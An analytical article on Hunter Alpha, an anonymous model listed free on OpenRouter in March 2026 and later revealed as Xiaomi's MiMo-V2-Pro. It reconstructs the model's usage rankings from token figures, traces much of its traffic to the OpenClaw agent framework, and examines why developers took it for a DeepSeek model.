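# Hunter Alpha: how an anonymous Xiaomi model reached first place in OpenRouter usage in March 2026

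## What was Hunter Alpha, and where did it appear?

Hunter Alpha was the codename of a large language model that appeared on OpenRouter, a service for software developers, on 11 March 2026. It was free to use, and its page did not say who had made it. Many developers guessed that the Chinese company DeepSeek was quietly testing its next model. A week later the phone and car manufacturer Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an early build of its own model, MiMo-V2-Pro, and that it had led OpenRouter's daily usage chart for several days.

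### OpenRouter and its rankings

Developers who build software on language models rarely want to depend on a single one, because prices change, better models come out, and providers have outages. But dealing with several providers directly is laborious. Bispo's *How to Use the OpenRouter API to Access Multiple AI Models* explains that each has its own API, authentication method, usage limits and range of models.

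A gateway handles most of that work. The developer opens one account, pays into one balance and sends every request in one format, and the gateway passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter accepts requests in the format that OpenAI uses for its own models, so trying a new model, or dropping it later, takes little more than changing the model's name in the code.

According to OpenRouter's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company charges the providers' own prices and earns its money from a fee when customers buy credit. If one provider returns an error, OpenRouter automatically sends the request to the next one that runs the same model. Customers can make up to 50 requests a day to free models, or 1,000 if they have bought at least 10 credits. This cap doesn't depend on the length of the requests, so a customer who sends long prompts can still put a great deal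 of text through a free model.

OpenRouter started in early 2023. In August 2026, it reported handling more than 10 trillion tokens a day, from over 400 models and for more than 10 million developers and companies (OpenRouter, 2026). It also reported at least tenfold growth every year, so its volume in March was probably much smaller. It published these figures when it was sold to the payments company Stripe. Riley (2026) gave the price as $7.5 billion in *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal*.

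A token, the unit in those figures, is a short piece of text, often part of a word. OpenRouter counts the tokens that a user sends to a model (prompt tokens) and the tokens that the model writes back (completion tokens), and ranks models by the total. The daily chart covers the last complete day, and the weekly chart covers the last seven. OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) cautions that the charts measure "adoption, not quality", and that they cover only traffic through OpenRouter, not what a model's maker serves directly. For a model without a known maker, though, the charts are one of the few public signs that other developers are using it.

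### What users saw on 11 March

During the week the model was anonymous, OpenRouter's page *Hunter Alpha* (2026) listed a release date of 11 March, a price of $0 per million tokens for both input and output, and a context window of 1,048,576 tokens. The page named no company, and the model's identifier, "openrouter/hunter-alpha", had the gateway's own name where the maker's name would normally be.

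A context window is the most text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. When a conversation or a body of code outgrows the window, the developer has to cut or summarise some of it. Hunter Alpha's window was 1,048,576 tokens, usually rounded to one million, which is nearly 800,000 English words at the common estimate of about three-quarters of a word per token. Free access to a window of that size was unusual. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agent systems, told Reuters that most leading models with such a window "come with real cost at scale" (Baptista, 2026, *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing*).

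A two-sentence description below the specifications presented Hunter Alpha as a one-trillion-parameter model "built for agentic use", strong at long-range planning and multi-step tasks, and reliable enough for "frameworks like OpenClaw". These claims came without benchmark results. A separate note warned that the provider logged all prompts and completions.

The reference to OpenClaw indicates which users the maker had in mind. An agent framework is software that lets a model carry out a task in many steps. The model requests a tool, such as a file search or a terminal command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next step. These results accumulate in the prompt, which is one reason agents benefit from a long context window. Agents also depend on a model that follows instructions exactly, since one malformed tool request can make the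 rest of the task fail. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that connects to its user's messaging apps and can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send email. In March 2026 users of all kinds in China were rapidly adopting it, according to the Reuters report carried by The Standard.

OpenRouter later described Hunter Alpha as a "stealth model", meaning one that the public can use under a codename while its maker stays unnamed. Another stealth model, Pony Alpha, had appeared on OpenRouter in February, and the Chinese company Zhipu AI acknowledged it five days later as part of its GLM-5 system. OpenRouter's pages for many earlier stealth models included a standard sentence describing each as a "cloaked model" offered to gather feedback. Hunter Alpha's description had no such sentence, so developers had to infer from the missing name that somebody was running a test.

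### From the listing to the disclosure

The episode took just over a week. OpenRouter listed Hunter Alpha on 11 March. By 15 March it had processed more than 160 billion tokens, according to the OpenRouter statistics that Baptista cited. Baptista's report for Reuters on 18 March brought the DeepSeek rumour to a general audience. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenRouter had responded to requests for comment. On the same day, Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Pro and disclosed that Hunter Alpha had been an early version of it. On 19 March Luo Fuli, who runs the Xiaomi team responsible, posted about the launch on X, and RTHK quoted the post in *Xiaomi admits being behind mystery AI model 'ambush'* (2026). OpenRouter has since added a banner to the Hunter Alpha page that directs visitors to the released model.

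In her post, Luo called the launch "a quiet ambush", now the best-known phrase from the episode. She added that nobody had planned it as one, because the shift from chatbots to agents had come so fast that her own team barely believed it. This is plausible as a remark about timing, but the anonymous listing can hardly have been an accident, and its text addressed users of agents from the first day. In VentureBeat's *Xiaomi stuns with new MiMo-V2-Pro LLM nearing GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 performance*, Luo also explains that the team had settled the model's structure months earlier, and that this gave it an advantage once demand for agents took off.

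### Luo Fuli and the MiMo team

MiMo is the name of both Xiaomi's family of language models and the team that builds them. Xiaomi is the world's third-largest smartphone maker and also sells electric cars, following a push in the early 2020s that produced the SU7. It came late to language models, releasing its first, the small MiMo-7B, in April 2025.

Luo joined in November of that year. She had studied computer science at Beijing Normal University and computational linguistics at Peking University, then worked on multilingual models at Alibaba's research institute, the DAMO Academy. In 2022 she moved to High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and later became a researcher at DeepSeek, where she worked on the DeepSeek-V2 model. These details come from a career summary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *31岁罗福莉入职小米仅10个月 晋升22级触达职级天花板* (2026). In her post of 19 March, Luo also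 mentioned building DeepSeek R1, the low-cost model that contributed to a worldwide fall in technology shares in 2025.

Luo first appeared publicly for Xiaomi on 17 December 2025, presenting MiMo-V2-Flash at a company conference, according to TMTPost's *Luo Fuli Debuts Xiaomi MiMo-V2-Flash MoE Model at 2025 Ecosystem Partner Conference* (2025). Xiaomi published the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone could download and run it. Luo was already a minor celebrity in China by then. Peking University's *How Luo Fuli Keeps an Earthy Touch* (2026), a profile from January, reports that she objected to the label "genius prodigy" and asked for "a quiet place on the Internet". She still led the team in September 2026, when Xiaomi promoted her to its highest pay grade, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi promotes MiMo team lead Luo Fuli to its top job level* (2026).

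### The model behind the codename

According to Xiaomi's announcement, MiMo-V2-Pro has more than one trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Parameters are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model writes. A conventional network uses every parameter to process every token, but MiMo-V2-Pro has a mixture-of-experts design. Its layers contain many smaller sub-networks, called "experts", and a routing component picks a few of them for each token. The operator still needs enough memory to hold all the parameters, but the computation for each token is closer to that of a 42-billion-parameter model. MiMo-V2-Flash had the same type of design and was roughly a third of the size.

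Long prompts take a lot of computation because of attention, the mechanism language models use to relate the tokens in a text to one another. In its standard form, the model compares each token with all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A prompt that filled Hunter Alpha's context window would require about 550 billion comparisons in every layer. MiMo-V2-Pro avoids most of them with what Xiaomi calls hybrid attention. In seven out of eight layers, the model compares each token only with its recent neighbours, and in the eighth it covers the whole text. The proportion in MiMo-V2-Flash was five out of six. Another component speeds up answers by predicting several tokens at once.

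Xiaomi published these details about the released model. Hunter Alpha very probably shared them, since the trillion parameters and million-token window on its page match and a company would not normally rebuild a network of that size within a week. But Xiaomi describes Hunter Alpha as "an early internal test build" and reports that another week of work before the release significantly improved long-context handling and stability when the model runs as an agent, both of which the listing had advertised. A developer who tried Hunter Alpha on a long agent task in mid-March therefore could not assume that MiMo-V2-Pro would behave the same way. Xiaomi also cites favourable comments from early testers, but notes that they do not reflect the final performance. It does not say in its announcement whether everyone who used Hunter Alpha that week was using the same build.

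OpenRouter lists text and images as input for Hunter Alpha, but VentureBeat found that MiMo-V2-Pro did not support images at its release. There is no public explanation for this discrepancy. Xiaomi may have removed the feature, or OpenRouter's listing may have been wrong from the start.

Xiaomi had a second anonymous model on OpenRouter, codenamed Healer Alpha, for images and sound. Its description promised "vision, hearing, reasoning, and action capabilities", and its context window of 262,000 tokens was a quarter the size of Hunter Alpha's. Xiaomi released it on 18 March as MiMo-V2-Omni, together with MiMo-V2-Pro and a speech synthesis model, MiMo-V2-TTS. The Omni model handles images, video and audio in a single network and can operate software through the software's user interface. In one of the demonstrations described in The Decoder's *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents,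 robots, and voice*, it read product reviews in a browser, compared prices, haggled with a shop's customer service by chat and completed the purchase, while OpenClaw carried out the clicks.

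## Did Hunter Alpha reach first place, and on which chart?

Hunter Alpha probably reached first place, but only on OpenRouter's daily chart and only towards the end of its anonymous week. In its 18 March announcement, Xiaomi said that the model topped that chart "for multiple days" and processed more than 1 trillion tokens in total. Other figures from the same days make the claim believable, but no known dated daily chart confirms it. On the weekly chart, Hunter Alpha came seventh in the only calendar week that ended before Xiaomi revealed the model's name.

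### How OpenRouter counts usage

OpenRouter explains on its rankings page that it totals prompt and completion tokens by day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so a new day starts at 8 a.m. in Beijing and, in March, at 5 p.m. in California. On a Sunday, the daily chart shows Saturday's usage.

OpenRouter ranks each variant of a model separately. If a model has free and paid versions, its traffic is split between two entries, and both may rank lower than the model would with its traffic combined. Hunter Alpha had a single, free listing, so its traffic wasn't split. OpenRouter also omits from its charts any requests that a user or an app keeps private. If businesses use that setting more than hobbyists do, the charts understate the use of models that businesses prefer.

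This description comes from a version of the page with usage data up to 15 September 2026, six months after the episode. Most of it very probably applied in March as well. A copy of Hunter Alpha's listing from 13 March showed usage per day, split into prompt and completion tokens. OpenRouter's documentation for its rankings data gives the same formula for a daily series starting on 1 January 2025. Chinese press rankings from March include an entry called "Step 3.5 Flash (free)", which is consistent with variants being treated separately. It is harder to confirm that private requests were excluded in March, because only the later description mentions this.

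OpenRouter changed some details of the page during the year. In April, the chart of companies named the top nine and grouped the rest as "Others", according to CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an analysis of data captured on 14 April. By September, the chart named ten.

Tokens are also not a uniform unit. Each provider counts them with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and OpenRouter warns that tokens from different providers are not directly comparable. The same file can produce different totals for two models, so a lead of a few per cent may mean only that one tokenizer splits text more finely.

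Prompts also contribute far more tokens to the ranking than answers do. The listing from 13 March showed 65 billion prompt tokens and 4.02 billion completion tokens in a day, or about 16 tokens sent to Hunter Alpha for every token it wrote. A model can therefore rank high with relatively few requests if each one contains a lot of text. The separate Market Share chart counts requests, but OpenRouter notes that neither it nor the token rankings measure users or spending.

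### Seventh place in the week of 9 to 15 March

The most precisely dated ranking of Hunter Alpha is in *中国AI大模型调用量连续两周超越美国！神秘模型Hunter Alpha上榜* (宋, 2026), which the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily) published on 16 March. It uses OpenRouter data for the seven days up to the previous evening. Like Xiaomi, the newspaper uses a term that translates as "call volume", but its figures are in tokens.

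MiniMax M2.5, from the Chinese company MiniMax, led for the fifth week in a row, although its usage fell by 6%. Step 3.5 Flash, a free model from the Chinese company StepFun, came second after its usage grew by 79% in a week. DeepSeek V3.2 was third. Hunter Alpha was available on only five of the seven days, and for only part of the first of those days, so a daily average gives a fairer comparison than the weekly total.

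| Model | Rank | Tokens, 9–15 March | Days available | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 1 | 1.75 trillion | 7 | 250 billion |
| Step 3.5 Flash (free) | 2 | 1.34 trillion | 7 | 191 billion |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 1.04 trillion | 7 | 149 billion |
| Hunter Alpha | 7 | 0.666 trillion | 5 | 133 billion |

Even on this basis, Hunter Alpha trailed all three. It would have needed 350 billion tokens a day for five days to match MiniMax M2.5's weekly total. Its actual total was about 4% of the tokens OpenRouter handled that week, if the reported platform-wide figures are right.

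The article gives no separate totals for the two highest-ranked American models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Chinese models took the first three places, so neither can have processed more tokens than third-placed DeepSeek V3.2. Hunter Alpha would normally have passed all three models on a day when it processed more than roughly 149 billion tokens. To lead the chart, it also had to pass Step 3.5 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, which on an average day meant processing more than 250 billion. A slow day for MiniMax would have lowered that threshold.

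宋 puts the combined usage of the Chinese models on the chart at 4.69 trillion tokens. The four models in the table add up to more than that, so the newspaper evidently left Hunter Alpha out of the Chinese total while its maker was unknown.

Hunter Alpha very probably did not lead the weekly chart a few days later, just before the disclosure. On 18 March, the last seven complete days were 11 to 17 March, the model's entire time on OpenRouter, so its weekly count equalled its cumulative total. Xiaomi says only that this total had passed 1 trillion tokens, and a later snapshot, discussed below, suggests it was between 1.2 and 1.3 trillion. MiniMax M2.5 had processed 1.75 trillion in the week to 15 March, so its usage would have had to collapse within two days for Hunter Alpha to lead.

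A Xiaomi model topped the ranking for 16 to 22 March, but under the name MiMo-V2-Pro rather than Hunter Alpha, according to *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage* (Lv, 2026). The ranking treats Xiaomi's test version and official version as one model, according to *For three consecutive weeks, the usage of domestic models has surpassed that* (Wallstreetcn, 2026).

### The evidence for a daily lead

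Xiaomi illustrates its claim with an image of OpenRouter's leaderboard, but the announcement does not specify which days Hunter Alpha led, how many tokens it processed on those days or which model came second. By May, the daily usage section of OpenRouter's activity page for the model contained only the message "Not enough data to display yet."

*Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus topped the daily rankings on a Saturday in early April, two days after its launch, with more than 1.4 trillion tokens. Nobody appears to have published a similarly specific claim about Hunter Alpha's place on the daily chart. Anyone with an API key can check it in OpenRouter's daily data, which lists the top 50 models for each day and covers March 2026.

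Without that series, the case for a daily lead depends on arithmetic. The only daily figure with a firm date is a total of about 69 billion tokens, from the listing of 13 March. It probably describes 12 March, the last complete day before the listing. If so, and if the partial day of 11 March was no busier, Hunter Alpha processed at most 138 billion tokens in its first two days. That leaves at least 528 billion for 13, 14 and 15 March, an average of at least 176 billion a day. That minimum is above the daily average of DeepSeek V3.2, and so above that of any American model, but well below that of MiniMax M2.5.

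But Xiaomi describes usage as growing steadily. If so, Sunday 15 March was the busiest of the five days and may have approached or passed 250 billion tokens. A longer lead within that week is unlikely, because three days at 250 billion would total 750 billion, more than Hunter Alpha processed in all five. So unless its rivals had unusually quiet days, at least some of Xiaomi's "multiple days" must have been 16 and 17 March.

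Xiaomi's own total gives only a minimum for those two days. Going from 666 billion tokens on Sunday night to 1 trillion required another 334 billion, an average of 167 billion a day, which would not have been enough to lead.

Better evidence comes from *Chinese LLMs Surge Ahead* (AI Engineer Programming, 2026), a blog post that summarises other people's material. It describes an OpenRouter snapshot from the week of 16 March that lists 1.57 trillion tokens for Hunter Alpha and 7.98 trillion for MiniMax M2.5. MiniMax's figure is more than four times its total for the previous week, so these numbers almost certainly cover the last 30 days. Hunter Alpha had been available for little more than a week, so its 30-day count is its total since release. Subtracting the 666 billion tokens it had processed by 15 March leaves about 904 billion for the days after.

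The snapshot seems to cover slightly more than three days of the week, though the post gives no exact date. It gives OpenRouter's total for the week as 9.55 trillion tokens, a little under half of the 20.4 trillion that a second blog post, *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (AI Large-Model Wave and Transformation Guide, 2026), reports for the complete week of 16 to 22 March. The full-week figure is plausible, because the company shares and token counts in CodeSOTA's data imply about 19 trillion a week over the four weeks to mid-April.

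On that estimate, Hunter Alpha processed 275 to 300 billion tokens a day from 16 March, nearly a tenth of OpenRouter's traffic. MiniMax M2.5 had averaged 250 billion a day the week before. The post's other numbers also support this. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 518 billion tokens and Step 3.5 Flash about 100 billion higher, apparently for the unfinished week, and both are far below 904 billion. Its list of Chinese models in the top ten has Hunter Alpha first and MiniMax M2.5 second.

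This estimate is reconstructed from secondhand figures and assumes that the post's 30-day and weekly counts end on the same day. If the 30-day count ran a day longer, Hunter Alpha's average would fall to roughly 225 billion tokens a day, and its lead over MiniMax M2.5 would be doubtful. Still, the estimate is consistent with both parts of Xiaomi's claim. At 275 billion tokens a day or more, Hunter Alpha would have passed 1 trillion in total on 17 March, the day before the announcement, and would have led the daily chart with usage perhaps 10 to 20% above MiniMax's earlier average.

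### Conflicting figures

Sources give several other totals for Hunter Alpha, often without a date or a clear statement of the period covered. The highest daily figure comes from Digital Applied (2026), a company that sells search-optimisation audits. It wrote that the model was processing 500 billion tokens a day within a week of its appearance. The table compares these figures with the ones above.

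| Figure | Source | Date | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 billion | OpenRouter, first-hand | Copy of 13 March | One day's usage, probably 12 March |
| More than 160 billion | Baptista, citing OpenRouter | "As of Sunday", 15 March | One day's usage |
| 500 billion a week | No clear origin | None | An early or rounded weekly count |
| 666 billion | 宋, citing OpenRouter | 9–15 March | Weekly count, and the total since launch |
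| More than 1 trillion | Xiaomi, about its own model | 18 March | Total since launch |
| 1.57 trillion | AI Engineer Programming, secondhand | Week of 16 March | 30-day count, and so the total since launch |
| 500 billion a day | Digital Applied, secondhand | "Within a week" | Wrong as a sustained rate |

The most widely read of these figures comes from Reuters, where Baptista wrote that Hunter Alpha had "processed more than 160 billion tokens as of Sunday". If the weekly figure of 666 billion is right, this cannot be a running total, although it reads like one, because both figures come from OpenRouter and cover usage up to the same Sunday. A running total would have passed 160 billion by about Friday.

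However, 160 billion fits well as a single day's count. On Sunday, OpenRouter would have shown the figure for Saturday 14 March. If Saturday's usage was about 160 billion and usage grew every day, Sunday's usage must have been roughly 200 billion or more to reach the weekly total. That would be consistent with Hunter Alpha taking the lead on Sunday or Monday.

The figure of 500 billion tokens a week is too low for the week that ended on 15 March. It could come from someone who checked the weekly chart a day earlier, before OpenRouter had added Sunday's usage, in which case it does not contradict the 666 billion figure.

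Digital Applied's figure of 500 billion tokens a day is much harder to defend. Two days at that rate, on 16 and 17 March, would have brought the total to almost 1.67 trillion, more than the 1.57 trillion in a snapshot that probably ran to 18 March. A single day at 500 billion would fit the totals, but no other source supports it. The same article also lists a price of $0.30 per million tokens for Hunter Alpha, which was free. It is more likely that someone reported the weekly figure of 500 billion as a daily one.

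## Where did the traffic come from?

Most of Hunter Alpha's traffic probably came from OpenClaw. BestHub's *Inside Xiaomi’s Hunter Alpha*, a condensed English version of a Chinese blog post, contains the only known breakdown by application. It lists 675 billion tokens for OpenClaw, 50.1 billion for Kilo Code and 38.6 billion for Roo Code. The last two are agents that write software inside a code editor.

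### The breakdown by application

The three applications together used 764 billion tokens. Hunter Alpha's total was 666 billion on the evening of 15 March, so the breakdown must date from 16 March or later. The table compares the breakdown with two possible totals for the anonymous week: Xiaomi's announced minimum of 1 trillion tokens, and 1.25 trillion, the midpoint of the range estimated above.

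| Application | Tokens | Share of 1 trillion | Share of 1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 675 billion | 68% | 54% |
| Kilo Code | 50.1 billion | 5% | 4% |
| Roo Code | 38.6 billion | 4% | 3% |
| All other traffic | 236 to 486 billion | 24% | 39% |

These numbers are secondhand. They may come from a chart of Hunter Alpha's coding usage in Xiaomi's announcement, but the announcement's text gives no figures. OpenRouter's page for the model no longer lists any applications. BestHub's summary also isn't fully reliable. It gives MiMo-V2-Pro a score of 84.0 on PinchBench, a test of models running OpenClaw, while Xiaomi lists 81.0.

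A statement from Kilo, the company behind Kilo Code, partly supports the breakdown. Kilo wrote after the disclosure that Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha had quickly become "top Kilo and OpenClaw performers", naming the same two applications that lead the breakdown. However, "performers" could refer to quality as well as usage, and Kilo was promoting a free week of the released models at the time.

The other check is CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?*, which adds up token counts from the model lists that OpenRouter publishes for individual applications. In its data from 14 April, Hunter Alpha had 741.6 billion tokens across 13 of 30 applications, with no breakdown among the 13. The count includes only the 20 most-used models in each application and covers 30 days, so it misses most of the days up to 15 March. Even so, the total is about four-fifths of the 904 billion tokens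 that Hunter Alpha probably processed from 16 March until the snapshot later that week, so known applications very likely produced most of the traffic.

The rest of the traffic is hard to identify. OpenRouter credits tokens to an application only if the software includes its name or web address in each request, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) explains. This is optional, so a developer's private script or a company's internal tool can use a model heavily without appearing in any list of applications.

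### Were the top applications coding tools?

Xiaomi says in its announcement that the top applications during the test "were all coding-focused tools", and that this confirms the model is useful in real software development. If the breakdown is right, the first claim is wrong about the largest application, OpenClaw, which Xiaomi calls a "general-purpose agent framework" on the same page.

OpenRouter doesn't class OpenClaw as a coding tool either. In a copy of OpenRouter's *App & Agent Rankings* (2026) from 27 March, OpenClaw is labelled "Personal Agents", ranks first in the productivity category, and doesn't appear in the separate list of coding agents. Kilo Code leads that list and Roo Code is fourth.

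Xiaomi's developer documentation has a weaker version of the claim, that the most frequently used applications were "mostly programming-specific tools". The difference may be due to translation. "Mostly" is correct by number of applications, since two of the three in the breakdown are coding tools, but those two account for only 12% of the three applications' combined tokens.

OpenClaw's users also ask it to write code, and one of Xiaomi's demonstrations shows MiMo-V2-Pro building a web page inside OpenClaw. Some of the 675 billion tokens therefore came from programming, but an application's name doesn't show what people used it for, and neither Xiaomi nor OpenRouter has published a breakdown by task. The figures are better evidence that Hunter Alpha was popular for running agents than that programmers had adopted it for their work.

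### Why agents use so many tokens

A language model served through an API normally keeps no memory between requests, so an agent framework has to send everything the model needs at every step of a task. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (Ding, Zhu and Liu, 2025) divides this material into three parts: a system prompt with instructions and descriptions of the available tools, the history of earlier steps, and the newest message or tool result. The history grows with each step, and the framework resends all of it.

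Suppose that the system prompt has S tokens, each new message or tool result has p tokens, and each of the model's replies has o tokens. Over N steps, the prompts then add up to

N × S + p × N(N + 1)/2 + o × N(N − 1)/2.

The last two terms grow roughly with the square of the number of steps. For example, an agent might work for 40 steps with a 10,000-token system prompt, 2,000 tokens of new material per step and 300-token replies.

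| Step | Prompt tokens at this step | All tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,300 |
| 10 | 32,700 | 226,500 |
| 20 | 55,700 | 683,000 |
| 40 | 101,700 | 2,286,000 |

The whole task uses almost 2.3 million tokens, but only about 102,000 of them are distinct text and the rest are repeats. Doubling the number of steps to 80 would raise the total to 8.25 million, or 3.6 times as much.

A single chat question uses far fewer tokens. Ding and colleagues cite WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, in which the average prompt has 296 tokens and the average answer has 441. A question and its answer therefore total roughly 750 tokens, so the 40-step task counts for as much in OpenRouter's rankings as about 3,000 chat questions.

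The assumptions are rough, but the average of 57,000 tokens per request is realistic. CodeSOTA's *Who burns the most on LLM inference* (2026) lists tokens and requests for 39 applications over the 30 days to 24 August. Dividing tokens by requests gives an average of about 58,000 for OpenClaw and 82,000 for Kilo Code. Janitor AI and HammerAI, where people chat with fictional characters, average about 16,000 and 4,000. By then, OpenClaw's traffic on OpenRouter had fallen to less than 1% of its March level, so its average may have been different during the Hunter Alpha test.

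Hunter Alpha's traffic was mostly prompt tokens, as is typical of agents. In the listing from 13 March, they made up about 94% of the day's tokens, compared with 40% in WildChat.

Ding and colleagues analysed 90 days of OpenRouter traffic from early 2025 and also ran tasks through Cline, another coding agent, with a range of models. In the general traffic, the median model produced 11 output tokens for every 100 input tokens. In the Cline tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 produced about one per 100, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 produced between four and five. Hunter Alpha produced about six. That would fit agents supplying most of the day's tokens while other people tried the model in ordinary conversation. Long documents sent for summary would also raise the input share, so the ratio alone can't prove that the traffic came from agents, and it covers only one early day.

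### What drew users to Hunter Alpha

Price matters much more for an agent than for a chat. At Claude Sonnet 4.6's list prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the 40-step task above would cost about $7. Many providers charge less for repeated text that they have stored (cached), and full use of this discount would reduce the cost to about $1.20. Running 25 such tasks a day would still cost around $30, whereas Hunter Alpha was free. By 13 March, at least one online guide showed OpenClaw users how to make Hunter Alpha their default model, promising that it would replace a bill of $50 to $100 a month.

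But being free can't be the whole explanation. Step 3.5 Flash was also free, and Hunter Alpha still became one of the busiest models within days. Healer Alpha, Xiaomi's other anonymous model, was free too and appeared in the same week. It should also have benefited from curiosity about an unnamed model, but it evidently had far less usage than Hunter Alpha. In CodeSOTA's April data, the two models listed under OpenRouter's own name total 744.8 billion tokens, which leaves only about 3 billion for whichever model is listed with Hunter Alpha. Healer Alpha may have had more usage outside each application's top 20.

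The million-token context window was one of the clearest differences between the two. In a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the engineer Nabil Haouam said that the "1-million-token context paired with reasoning capability and free access" stood out. His emphasis on the combination is persuasive, because few developers could have found all three elsewhere.

It is less clear how many people needed a window that large, and for most users it was probably more of a reassurance than a necessity. Even the last and longest prompt in the 40-step example would fit into Healer Alpha's window of 262,000 tokens, as would the average request from OpenClaw or Kilo Code in August. Some sessions are much longer than average, though, and they contribute a disproportionate share of tokens. A large window can also raise the token count of users who could manage with less, because it lets a framework keep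 the entire history when it would otherwise have to shorten it.

OpenClaw's users adopted Hunter Alpha far more readily than Kilo Code's did. On 27 March, OpenRouter reported 5.15 trillion tokens for OpenClaw over the past week, up 48%, and 1.38 trillion for Kilo Code, up 8%. That puts their totals for the previous week, which largely overlaps with the anonymous test, at about 3.5 trillion and 1.3 trillion. On these figures, Hunter Alpha handled roughly 19% of OpenClaw's traffic and 4% of Kilo Code's.

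The model was free and anonymous for both groups, so something else must explain the gap. The listing mentioned OpenClaw by name, and Xiaomi says it trained MiMo-V2-Pro on a variety of agent frameworks, so the model may have worked well with OpenClaw. OpenClaw users could also switch to it easily. OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* explains that they can select any model by naming it in a configuration file, and suggests trying free ones. Professional programmers may have been more reluctant to send their employers' code to an unknown company that logged every prompt.

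OpenClaw's rapid spread in China presumably enlarged the pool of potential users, but there are no published figures on where Hunter Alpha's users were, so how much this added to the model's traffic is unknown. OpenClaw's spread also doesn't explain why these users chose Hunter Alpha over the other Chinese models available to them. Most likely, a fast-growing group of users with very high token consumption found a free model that suited their software. The long context window and the mystery about who made the model added to its appeal, but neither would have produced a trillion tokens of usage without the agents.

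### How one application can decide a ranking

OpenClaw generated enough traffic to put a model in first place by itself. Its estimated 3.5 trillion tokens in the week of the test amount to about 500 billion a day, twice the daily average of MiniMax M2.5, which led the weekly chart. If half of OpenClaw's traffic had gone to one model, that model could have led the daily chart without any other users. By 27 March, the leading model on OpenRouter had 3.28 trillion tokens for the week, still less than OpenClaw's estimated total for the week of the test.

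OpenClaw's users pick their own models rather than having one company choose for them, but they tend to see the same guides and rankings. On its OpenClaw page, OpenRouter ranks models by how much OpenClaw users rely on them and says the ranking "can help you choose the best LLMs for your OpenClaw setup". An early lead can therefore bring a model more users.

A small number of users could also have put Hunter Alpha in first place. If OpenRouter's higher cap of 1,000 free requests a day applied to the model, one customer could run 25 of the 40-step tasks every day, using 57 million tokens. About 4,800 such customers would generate 275 billion tokens a day, the level at which Hunter Alpha probably took first place. The real number of users was almost certainly higher, because few people would reach the cap every day.

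Willison found a small-scale example in 2025, on the OpenRouter page for a plugin he had written. On one day in August, a single model accounted for 480 million of the 520 million tokens that the plugin's users sent and received. He guessed that "someone" had been running a lot of traffic through it.

Neither Xiaomi nor OpenRouter has published how many people used Hunter Alpha, how many requests they made or how many tasks the model completed. Hunter Alpha's 675 billion tokens would correspond to about 12 million requests at OpenClaw's August average, about 295,000 of the 40-step tasks, or 900 million chat questions. All three figures are converted from the token count rather than measured.

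The token count also doesn't measure whether the tasks succeeded. An agent that repeats a failed step resends its growing history each time, so a failure can use more tokens than a success. Models also use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In the tests by Ding and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 Flash used an average of 877,000 tokens per task and DeepSeek V3 used 78,000. If two models like these did equal amounts of work, the one that used more tokens would rank far higher on OpenRouter.

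## Why did so many people take it for a DeepSeek model?

Developers were already waiting for DeepSeek's next large model, V4, and Hunter Alpha's listing matched what they had read about it. The other clues mostly fitted any Chinese developer. At least one tester publicly doubted the DeepSeek theory before Xiaomi's disclosure, but nobody is known to have named Xiaomi.

### The case for DeepSeek

The most visible clues were the trillion parameters and the million-token context window. The AI engineer Daniel Dewhurst told Baptista that both figures had circulated for V4 since early in the year, and Chinese outlets expected a launch as early as April. But the match was between an unverified claim on an anonymous page and a rumour. Users could test the context window with very long prompts, but they had no direct way to check the parameter count.

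The reports about V4 were thin. Verdent's *DeepSeek V4*, a software vendor's guide from February, cites research papers, news reports based on anonymous insiders, and analysis by the technical community. One paper, from January, described a way to keep training stable at trillion-parameter scale. Verdent warned that such papers covered components and did not confirm what V4 would contain. Reuters had earlier reported that V4 would launch in mid-February, but it did not. By 18 March, V4 had missed five expected release dates, according to Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026), an article with few named sources. The delays made a secret test of V4 believable, but they would also have made almost any large Chinese model released that spring look like V4.

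DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April, more than five weeks after Xiaomi claimed Hunter Alpha as its own. The rumours were right about the month and the million-token window but wrong about the size. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) lists two versions, V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash with 284 billion.

Dewhurst thought the strongest signal was the model's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before an answer. "Reasoning style is hard to disguise," he told Reuters, because it tends to reflect how a model was trained. That is a reasonable argument for related training, but it doesn't establish which company built the model. A model can pick up another model's style by training on its outputs, which is called distillation, and researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs. Luo Fuli, who ran Xiaomi's team, had come from DeepSeek. No public evidence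 shows that either explanation applies here, and Baptista does not report which features Dewhurst compared.

Some people suspected other developers. BestHub mentions guesses that OpenAI had made the model. Intelligibberish describes a theory that it was Zhipu AI's GLM-6, because the same OpenRouter account had earlier released Zhipu's Pony Alpha. But both models' identifiers began with "openrouter/", the gateway's own name, so the shared account did not indicate who had built them.

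### What the model said about itself

Reuters also questioned the chatbot, which called itself a Chinese model trained mainly on Chinese text. It gave May 2025 as the cutoff date for its training data, and DeepSeek's chatbot gave the same month. When Reuters asked who had made it, the chatbot replied that it knew only its name, parameter scale and context window length.

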